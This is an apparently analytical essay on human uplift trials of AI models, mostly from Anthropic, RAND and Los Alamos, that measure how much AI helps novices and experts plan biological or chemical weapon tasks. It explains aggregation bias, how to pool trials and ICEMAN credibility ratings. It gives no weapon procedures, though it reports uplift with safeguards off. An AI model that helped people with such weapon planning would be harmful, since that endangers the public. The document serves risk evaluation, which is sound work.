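Most of the trials come from Anthropic, which reports them in system cards, the safety documents published with its Claude models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with such a trial, although OpenAI had published one in 2024. Outside the companies, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a trial at RAND, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the pilot reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

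| Trial | Participants | AI system | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of mixed backgrounds, in 12 teams | Two chatbots with safeguards on | Plan an attack, up to 80 hours each | No significant difference |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Three days of laboratory work with harmless bacteria | 3 of 5 succeeded with AI, 1 of 5 without (first attempt) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Novices, 8–10 per group | Claude Opus 4, safeguards off | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon, up to two days | 63% with AI, 25% without (2.53-fold) |
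| Anthropic, 2025 | PhD-level biologists, 10 with AI and 11 without | Claude Opus 4.5 | Write a laboratory protocol for a virus, four days | 0.668 out of 1 with AI (1.97-fold) |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 20 molecular biologists with PhDs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Devise new biological methods, up to 20 hours | About twofold |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists, 12 with AI and 6 without | Claude Mythos Preview, safeguards off | Write a laboratory protocol for a virus, 16 hours over three days | Significantly better with AI |
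| Anthropic, June 2026 | Chemists with PhDs, 7 with AI and 3 without | Claude Mythos 5, safeguards off | Plan involving a new chemical agent | "Significant uplift", no scores given |

The Los Alamos result is very weak evidence of uplift. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still happen 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. After a second attempt, the paper reports four successes out of five with AI and three out of five without, but its description of the control group accounts for only two successes. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the trial, calls the direction of the result suggestive, and a trial of ten people can support little more than that.

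The Mythos Preview trial is sometimes quoted as showing a rise in scores from 0.37 to 0.64 among 33 participants. Those scores come from a chart, and *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, puts the control group at 0.27, which would make the gain 2.4-fold rather than 1.7-fold. The 33 also includes ten people who used the older Opus 4.6 and five runs in which the AI worked alone, so the comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet involves 18 people.

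Anthropic reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. A critical failure is a mistake that would by itself ruin the whole procedure.

Even the 1.97-fold figure for Opus 4.5 is unsettled. Anthropic first reported an average score of 0.668 with AI, which implies a control score of about 0.34, but later gave the average with AI as 0.61 in the card for Opus 4.6. If the control score stayed the same, the gain was 1.8-fold.

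### Why the gap between two trials is not an interaction

The fairest comparison available uses Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic tested with both novices and experts. Novices scored 25% without the model and 63% with it, a gain of 38 points. In a separate trial, experts using the model scored 49.8%. Anthropic reports this as 1.82 times the control score, which implies a control score of about 27% and a gain of about 22 points. Both trials lasted up to two days, and the consultancy Deloitte wrote or applied the scoring rubric in each. The novices' gain was about 16 points larger, but this may not mean that novices benefit more than experts.

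The control scores undermine that conclusion. Without AI, experts scored 27% and novices scored 25%, although the experts knew far more biology, so the experts must have had a much harder task or a stricter rubric. Similar starting points remove some of the ambiguity about scales, but Opus 4 may have been better at the novices' task than at the experts'. Planning an acquisition draws on many kinds of general information, while a virus protocol requires specialised detail.

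Anthropic doesn't treat the novice and expert results as comparable either. It judged that the risk would remain acceptable with uplift of up to 2.8-fold in the novice trial, but registered anything above twofold in the later expert trial as an important warning sign.

The choice of model can reverse which group appears to gain more. In the same novice trial, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 achieved a 1.70-fold gain, less than the 1.82-fold gain of experts with Opus 4.

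Time and scoring also affect comparisons between trials. Experts with Opus 4.6 scored lower on virus protocols than experts with the older Opus 4.5 (0.52 against 0.61). Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group four, and the groups were also small enough for chance to explain the difference. Since two trials of similar people on the same task differed by 9 points in the unexpected direction, a gap of 16 points between trials of different people on different tasks is hard to interpret.

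The meaning of "expert" varies between trials. Anthropic calls the people in its Opus 4.5 trial "PhD-level experts", but in the Mythos 5 card it describes an exercise with PhD chemists as "non-expert", apparently because they did not specialise in weapons. Sorting trials by these labels would put similar people into opposite groups.

### Two trials with no interaction and a large gap

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Trial A gives people a week with a new model that has no safeguards, and AI adds 30 points for everyone. Trial B gives people one day with an older model that often refuses to answer, and AI adds 10 points for everyone.

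| | Share who are novices | Novices | Experts | Interaction within the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 90% | 20 → 50 | 50 → 80 | 0 |
| Trial B | 10% | 10 → 20 | 40 → 50 | 0 |

Within each trial, novices and experts gain equally. But if we compare the novices from trial A with the experts from trial B, novices appear to gain 20 points more. If we instead compare the experts from A with the novices from B, experts appear to gain 20 points more.

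Using each trial's average effect is no better. The average is 30 points in the trial where 90% of participants are novices and 10 points in the trial where 10% are, so it seems to rise by 20 points as the share of novices rises by 0.8. Extending that line to all-novice and all-expert trials gives a gap of 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 points.

Marlin, Godolphin and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis*, call this aggregation bias. In their example, medical trials with more women show larger effects. Women may still benefit no more than men, because those trials may differ in some other way.

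Recruiting 10,000 participants for each trial would leave the false gap the same size and make its confidence interval very narrow. A trial's interval accounts for chance in who took part, but not for the choice of model, task or time limit. If those choices make the effect of AI vary between trials with a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing one novice trial with one expert trial adds a standard error of 14 points that neither trial's interval includes.

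These differences might average out over many trials of each kind, but only if they were unrelated to expertise. They usually are related, because teams choose tasks to suit their participants. For example, the Los Alamos researchers recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Such a task could be a fairly ordinary procedure for novices but would have to be a very hard one for experts.

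### Both groups, but everyone had AI

In a 2026 exercise, Anthropic gave specialists and generalists the same task. It paired six PhD-level biologists, three plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, with people skilled at using AI. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic writes that this suggests access to the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

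The result is some evidence that no large gap remained once both groups had AI. But nobody worked without AI, so we don't know how much of a gap AI removed, if any. The AI specialists in each pair may also have mattered more than the biologists. If both kinds of pair were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance, so the ranking doesn't show that generalists were better.

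Anthropic's expert testers had mixed impressions of who gains most. Several who tried Mythos Preview independently reported that it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. But Anthropic writes that users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5 in chemistry work.

### How to pool trials properly

A pooled comparison has to start from trials that include both novices and experts, each with and without AI. Researchers estimate the interaction within each trial, which is the difference between AI's effect on novices and its effect on experts, and then combine the estimates. Because both groups in a trial had the same model, task and time limit, subtracting one effect from the other removes differences between trials in the average effect of AI. In the invented example, the interaction is zero in both trials,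 so the pooled estimate is zero.

The best version is an individual-participant meta-analysis, in which researchers collect every participant's record instead of relying on published averages. They can then define novices and experts in the same way throughout, keep pretest scores whole and apply the same statistical model to every trial. The calculation has two stages:

1. In each trial i, estimate the interaction dᵢ and its standard error SEᵢ, using the same regression as for a single trial.
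2. Average the interactions, giving each a weight of wᵢ = 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²). The standard error of the average is 1/√(sum of the weights).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true interactions from one trial to another. Setting it to zero assumes that the true interaction is identical everywhere. A random-effects model allows it to vary, which is more realistic when models and tasks differ. Suppose three trials produce these results, with τ = 6 points:

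| Trial | People | Novices' gain minus experts' gain | Standard error | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15 | 8.0 | 29% |
| 2 | 100 | −2 | 8.0 | 29% |
| 3 | 200 | 8 | 5.7 | 42% |

The pooled interaction is 7.1 points with a standard error of 5.4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.4 to 17.7. With τ = 0, it would run from −0.6 to 15.1. Three trials provide very little information about τ, so the team should report the result for several values of τ and how much the interaction might differ in a new setting. With τ = 6, the true interaction in a fourth trial could plausibly be between −9 and 23 points.

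Researchers can also fit all the records in a single regression:

score = aᵢ + bᵢ × AI + cᵢ × skill + d × (AI × skill).

Each trial needs its own a, b and c. If the trials shared one value of b, the regression would treat trial A's larger average effect as evidence about novices, and the aggregation bias would return. According to Marlin and colleagues, the two methods give similar results under matching assumptions, but the single regression is easier to get wrong.

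None of the trials in the table at the start of this section could contribute to a pooled estimate of how AI's effect differs between novices and experts. The RAND trial scored teams whose members had different backgrounds, and the others each recruited one broad kind of participant. The trials by Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues could not contribute either, because they gave AI only to novices. OpenAI's data are also unsuitable because its experts and students used different models. That leaves only RAND's later trial of hacking challenges, which cannot be pooled on its own.

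### What medical researchers do in practice

Medicine has far more data to pool. The meta-analyses that Gao and colleagues reviewed had a median of seven trials and 2,248 participants. Nearly all looked for effect modifiers, but few made clear that they compared people within trials.

Of the 336 plans for such analyses, 37 called for a within-trial comparison of at least one modifier, and 291 did not specify the kind of comparison. Of 149 published reports that looked for modifiers, 125 gave at least one interaction test, but only 14 stated that all of their comparisons were within trials. An interaction test alone doesn't show that a comparison was within trials, because a regression on pooled records can mix within-trial and between-trial comparisons.

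Some of the teams that did not mention separating the comparisons may still have done the analysis correctly, since the two-stage method separates them automatically. But an earlier review of meta-analyses from 2011 to 2014, cited by Marlin and colleagues, found that most of those that described their methods well enough to judge had not separated the comparisons properly. Gao and colleagues found that reports published after 2015 mentioned within-trial comparisons more often.

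### How many small trials would be enough

Pooling k trials of the same size gives a standard error of √((SE² + τ²)/k). In the invented trial of 100 people, half of them experts, the interaction has a standard error of 8 points. The table shows roughly how many such trials would give 80% power, compared with a single large trial.

| True interaction | People in one large trial | Trials of 100 if τ = 0 | Trials of 100 if τ = 4 | Trials of 100 if τ = 8 |
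|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 220 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 points | 500 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 5.6 points | 1,600 | 16 | 20 | 32 |

The last row corresponds to the earlier rule that an interaction half the size of the average effect needs 16 times as many people. If the true interaction were the same in every trial, 16 trials of 100 people would be exactly as informative as one trial of 1,600. If it varies, pooling takes more people, but it estimates the average interaction over many models and tasks, whereas the large trial measures it for only one of each.

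Trials as small as Anthropic's would be far too imprecise for this purpose. With 20 people, five in each of the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is about 18 points. Reliably detecting the 5.6-point interaction would take 80 such trials, even if the true value were the same in every trial.

### Obstacles to pooling

AI models change faster than anyone can accumulate trials. From the Opus 4 card in 2025 to the Mythos 5 card in 2026, Anthropic reported human trials with at least five models. A meta-analysis of 16 trials run one after another would mostly describe models that nobody uses any more. If the interaction is shrinking or reversing as models improve, the average would also be misleading. Running the trials at the same time avoids this. Eight laboratories could each recruit 100 people and use the same model, task and pretest, which would also keep τ small.

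Confidentiality is a more manageable problem. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results because they are sensitive, and a detailed rubric for a weapons task could itself be dangerous, so outside reviewers have to work with what the company publishes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB means chemical and biological) finds that most of Anthropic's judgement about that model depends on tests with people, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

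The two-stage method doesn't require companies to hand over records. They could agree on definitions, run the same code on their own data, and each share one interaction estimate and its standard error. An auditor would still need to check that the companies had followed the agreed analysis and reported every trial, including those with null results.

Incompatible rubrics are harder to fix. A ten-point gain on a weapons plan isn't equivalent to a ten-point gain on a virus protocol. Researchers often divide each trial's results by the standard deviation of its scores, but the standard deviation depends on who took part. A gain of 10 points is half a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 20 points, and a whole one if it is 10, so the same gain will look larger in a trial of very similar people.

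Rubrics also change within a single company. Deloitte updated the rubric for the novice trial, and Anthropic then rescored the results for an older model. That is good practice, and graders could do the same across trials by marking a sample of old submissions with a shared rubric. In new trials, every team could include one harmless common task with its own tasks. The teams could then pool the interactions from the common task and keep their more sensitive tasks private.

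## Rating the credibility of a claim

A claim about who gains most can have a small p-value and still be weak, because nobody predicted the result or because the researchers tested twenty characteristics. ICEMAN is a structured credibility rating for weighing such problems together. Medical researchers designed it for clinical trials, so it needs a few additions for trials of AI.

### How researchers developed it

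Schandelmaier and colleagues collected 150 publications on judging subgroup claims and extracted 36 candidate criteria. Nine outside experts and the six members of the core team scored the criteria for importance. They kept 20, merging some, dropped eight and made eight optional.

Seventeen trial researchers, review authors and journal editors each applied a draft checklist to a published claim and described their difficulties in an interview. The team revised the draft three times during the interviews and stopped recruiting when users no longer found major new problems. None of the earlier checklists had gone through user testing before publication.

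One form for both trials and meta-analyses proved too complicated, so there are two versions. The version for single trials has five questions, and the version for meta-analyses has eight.

### The five questions for a single trial

The rater first names one outcome, one measure of the effect and one effect modifier, and then chooses one of four answers to each question:

| Question | Definitely lowers credibility | Probably lowers it, or unclear | Probably raises it | Definitely raises it |
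|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | No: the idea came after the results, or the results contradicted it | Vague prediction, or no direction | They say so, but there is no protocol | Yes, in a protocol written beforehand |
| Does earlier evidence agree? | It points the other way | Little or none | Some, such as a non-significant difference in an earlier trial | Strong, such as a significant difference in a closely related trial |
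| Could chance explain the difference? (interaction p-value) | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01 and up to 0.05, or no test available | Above 0.005 and up to 0.01 | 0.005 or below |
| Did they test few modifiers, or correct for the number? | More than about ten without correction, or openly exploratory | Four to ten without correction, or number unknown | Three or fewer, but no protocol | Three or fewer with a protocol, or corrected |
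| If the modifier is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | They searched the data for a cut point | Cut point of unknown origin | Cut point chosen in advance | They used the whole range |

Missing information counts against the claim. An optional question covers other reasons to be more or less confident, such as whether the result holds with different cut points.

The rater then marks a point on a line divided into four bands:

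| Band | Rough probability that the difference is real | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Below 25% | Apply the overall effect to every group |
| Low | 25–50% | Apply the overall effect, but note the uncertainty |
| Moderate | 50–75% | Use separate effects, but note the uncertainty |
| High | Above 75% | Use separate effects |

The weakest answers should determine the band, not the average answer. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, the manual, suggest these rules:

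- If every answer lowers credibility, the rating is very low.
- Two or more "definitely lowers" answers usually limit the rating to low.
- One "definitely lowers" answer, or two "probably lowers" answers, usually limit it to moderate.
- If no answer lowers credibility, the rating is very likely high.

Schandelmaier and colleagues use the example of a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in injured patients. The drug seemed to prevent deaths from bleeding when patients received it within three hours, and to cause them when patients received it later. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, but they rated the claim only moderately credible, because there was little earlier evidence and the trial's researchers had called the analysis exploratory.

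### Known limits

The thresholds are arbitrary, as the developers acknowledge. The experts disagreed about whether to have thresholds and where to set them, especially for p-values. A p-value of 0.011 lowers credibility and 0.009 raises it, though the evidence is almost the same. The thresholds are also easy to misapply. The manual illustrates the category "0.005 or below" with an aspirin result whose p-value was 0.007.

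When ICEMAN appeared in 2020, nobody had measured its reliability (how often different raters agree). The developers planned to do so, but no later reliability study or revision is easy to find, and the University of Basel's *ICEMAN* page still listed only the original paper in late 2025. Two people can at least rate each claim separately, then discuss their differences, as the manual recommends and the reviewers did in *Oral Misoprostol Versus Vaginal Dinoprostone for Labor Induction*.

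Validity is harder to establish because too few people repeat subgroup analyses in new trials to show whether highly rated claims hold up more often. The probabilities attached to the bands are therefore informed guesses, which is a good reason to follow the manual's advice not to report credibility as a percentage.

Ratings also tend to cluster at the low end of the scale, as Sherry and colleagues found with cancer trials. The trials' researchers had definitely or probably predicted the direction for only seven of the 101 claims. Asking whether researchers predicted the direction therefore does little to separate good claims from bad ones, although it may help more in a field where teams routinely register predictions.

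ICEMAN rates claims that a difference exists, not claims that there is none. The label for its lowest rating obscures this because it includes "very likely no effect modification". *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria* gave that rating to a comparison between rural and mixed settings with a p-value of 0.94, and then had to add that the tool is not intended to rule out a true difference.

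This matters a great deal for small uplift trials. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that two groups' gains differ by half the average effect. A trial with 11% power finds no significant difference. The chance that the gains differ falls only to

(0.5 × 0.89) ÷ (0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 48%.

A rater could easily put a claimed difference from this trial in the band for probabilities below 25%. A very low rating should mean that the claim lacks support, not that there is evidence the groups gain equally.

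The instrument may also mislead when researchers measured the modifier after random assignment. The manual's example is a trial of intensive insulin treatment in hospital. The treatment seemed to increase deaths among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and reduce them among those who stayed longer. But insulin shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were not comparable. Sorting participants by how much they used a chatbot creates a similar problem.

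### Rating two claims from single trials

Some readers of the OpenAI trial have concluded that experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did. Cruces and colleagues concluded from their Argentine trial that people with less education gained more than those with more education. Both teams defined these groups before random assignment, so ICEMAN applies to both claims.

| Question | OpenAI: experts gained more | Cruces and colleagues: less educated people gained more |
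|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted? | Probably lowers. OpenAI wanted to study both groups but published no prediction. | Probably lowers. The team registered the groups but treated the direction as an open question. |
| Earlier evidence? | Probably lowers. There was no comparable biology trial, and early workplace studies mostly pointed the other way. | Probably raises. Weaker performers gained more in most workplace experiments, but those experiments compared people within one occupation. |
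| Chance? | Definitely lowers. OpenAI reported no interaction test, but the p-value is probably above 0.1. | Definitely raises. The difference is 3.3 standard errors from zero, so p is about 0.0008. |
| Few modifiers? | Probably lowers. There is no published protocol, and readers could choose among five outcomes. | Definitely raises. Education was the registered main comparison. |
| Cut points? | Not applicable. OpenAI recruited two separate groups. | Probably raises. The team registered the cutoff in advance. |
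| Rating | Very low | Moderate, close to high |

The OpenAI claim clearly has very low credibility, because every applicable answer counts against it. A lenient rater could call the missing interaction test "unclear", but the rating would still be very low.

The Argentine claim is harder to rate, because the manual has no rule for a single answer of "probably lowers". A rater who considered the workplace evidence too mixed to count as support would record a second "probably lowers", which would limit the rating to moderate. In the claim's favour, the result held when Cruces and colleagues tried other education cutoffs. If they had also registered a correct prediction of the result's direction, which would have cost nothing extra, the claim would probably have earned a high rating.

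### Rating a claim drawn from separate trials

The claim that novices gain most from AI in biology comes mainly from comparing trials that recruited only novices with trials that recruited only experts, so the meta-analysis version is the closest fit. It keeps four of the five questions, drops the one about earlier evidence and adds four about how researchers combined the trials.

Strictly, neither version fits. Nobody has carried out the meta-analysis, and the rater can't name a single outcome because the trials scored different tasks. The table shows what a rater would record if they ignored both problems.

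| Question | Answer for "novices gain most from AI in biology" |
|---|---|
| Comparison within trials? | Definitely lowers. It is entirely between trials. |
| Similar difference in each trial? | Not applicable. There are not two within-trial comparisons to compare. |
| Many trials? | Definitely lowers. For any one model, there are at most one or two trials per group. |
| Direction predicted? | Definitely lowers. Readers formed the claim after seeing the results. |
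| Chance? | Probably lowers. There is no interaction test, and the published figures don't allow one. |
| Few modifiers? | Probably lowers. Nobody has recorded how many characteristics readers considered. |
| Random-effects model? | Probably lowers. There is no statistical model at all. |
| Cut points? | Probably lowers. Each team drew its own line between novices and experts. |
| Rating | Very low |

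Novices may still gain most on some biology tasks, but these trials can't show it.

People sometimes combine this claim with the one about the OpenAI trial. If novices gain most and experts gain more than students, the benefit of AI must fall as people acquire some expertise and then rise again as they acquire more. That is possible, because experts may ask much better questions than students. But Schandelmaier and colleagues warn against irregular patterns across ordered groups when the patterns lack a plausible explanation, and both claims here have very low credibility.

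Neither version covers claims about final levels, such as "novices with AI outperform experts" or "experts with AI get furthest", because these claims don't compare gains.

### Three checks to add for AI

Raters name an outcome scale at the start, but ICEMAN has no question about whether it is a good one, so the same trial could get different ratings on two scales. For AI trials, raters should also ask whether the same group gains more on every defensible scale. The Argentine result passes this test reasonably well, since only an implausibly large stretch of the scale would remove it.

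**Equal access to the model.** In OpenAI's trial, experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. ICEMAN would still give a high rating to the claim that experts gained more if OpenAI had enrolled 5,000 people, registered that prediction beforehand, cited an earlier trial with the same result and found a p-value of 0.001.

A rater could mention unequal access under the optional question, but its most severe answer, that credibility is "probably decreased", is too mild. Unequal access should stop the assessment, just as a modifier measured after random assignment usually does. Access includes safeguards, tools, training and time, as well as which model people use. The Argentine trial passes this test because both education groups used the same assistant based on GPT-4.1.

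The credibility of a claim depends partly on whether it still holds for newer models. Aspirin is the same drug today as in the 1988 heart-attack trial, but newer AI systems have already overtaken the ones in these trials. A team can run a newer model alone on the old tasks to see whether the reason for the difference in gains still applies.

In the Argentine trial, less educated participants gained 0.408 standard deviations more from AI than more educated ones. If a newer model wrote excellent answers and everyone handed them in, the difference in gains would equal the gap between the groups without AI, which was 0.548, so the claim would probably still hold on that task. The OpenAI claim may not hold with a newer model. If experts gained more because they could spot GPT-4's mistakes, a more accurate model could shrink or reverse the difference.

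When a difference seems to depend on a weakness that newer models don't have, the claim should name the old model and stay in the past tense until someone repeats the trial.

### How well a clinical instrument transfers

The questions about chance, multiple tests and cut points apply to uplift trials almost unchanged, because they concern statistics more than medicine. It is harder to score well on the question about earlier evidence, because strong support requires something like a significant difference in a closely related trial, and hardly any uplift trials have compared novices with experts.

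A team that runs one of the first such trials may also have good reason to register "no prediction". Its claim then can't normally be rated above moderate, however small the p-value. That limit seems fair, because the lack of a prediction and the lack of a replication each probably lower credibility.

ICEMAN's default scepticism applies less well to trials of AI assistance. Its developers chose that default because few medical subgroup analyses show an apparent difference, and attempts to replicate those differences rarely succeed. It is more plausible that expertise changes the effect of AI assistance than that a typical characteristic in a medical database changes the effect of a drug. In the invented trial where novices gain 25 points and experts gain 10, applying the overall effect to both groups would mean reporting a gain of 17.5 points for everyone. When a claim about expertise is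 rated low in credibility, the team should publish each group's estimate and interval as well as the average.

Sponsors' incentives may differ too. The manual cites studies suggesting that industry-funded medical trials are more prone to spurious subgroup claims, especially when the overall result is not significant. A drug company benefits from finding a group that its product helps, while an AI developer testing for misuse may prefer to find that no group gains much. ICEMAN doesn't cover claims that no group gains much, so they need the equivalence tests and upper bounds described earlier.

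*Potential clinical impact of predictive modeling of heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) applies a modified version of the ICEMAN criteria to statistical models that combine many patient characteristics. Claims met the criteria in 87% of cases when the model sorted patients by their predicted risk without treatment, but in only 32% when it estimated each patient's benefit directly. Confirmation in outside data was critical to the credibility of claims based on direct estimates. In an uplift trial, a pretest score is the closest equivalent to predicted risk, so these results mildly support testing whether benefit varies with pretest score before trying anything more elaborate.

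### Wording for each band

The manual recommends reporting the band with the main reasons for it. Only a high rating justifies the present tense, because "novices gain more" is a prediction about other people, whereas "novices gained more" describes the participants. The examples below for the high and low bands are invented.

| Band | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| High | "Novices gain more than experts from this model on this task. The difference was 15 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 8 to 22), as we had predicted and as an earlier trial had found." |
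| Moderate | "Less educated participants gained more from a GPT-4.1 assistant on a short business task (1.24 standard deviations, against 0.83 for the more educated). The difference is probably real, but the researchers had not predicted its direction, and it may not apply to other tasks." |
| Low | "Participants with lower pretest scores seemed to gain more: 8 points for each standard deviation (95% confidence interval 1 to 15). We tested six characteristics and had not predicted this result, so it needs a new trial." |
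| Very low, single trial | "Accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. The trial does not show which group gains more, because the difference could easily be due to chance and the groups used different versions of GPT-4." |
| Very low, separate trials | "Some trials have measured what novices gain from AI in biology, and others what experts gain. They used different tasks and models, so they do not show who gains more." |
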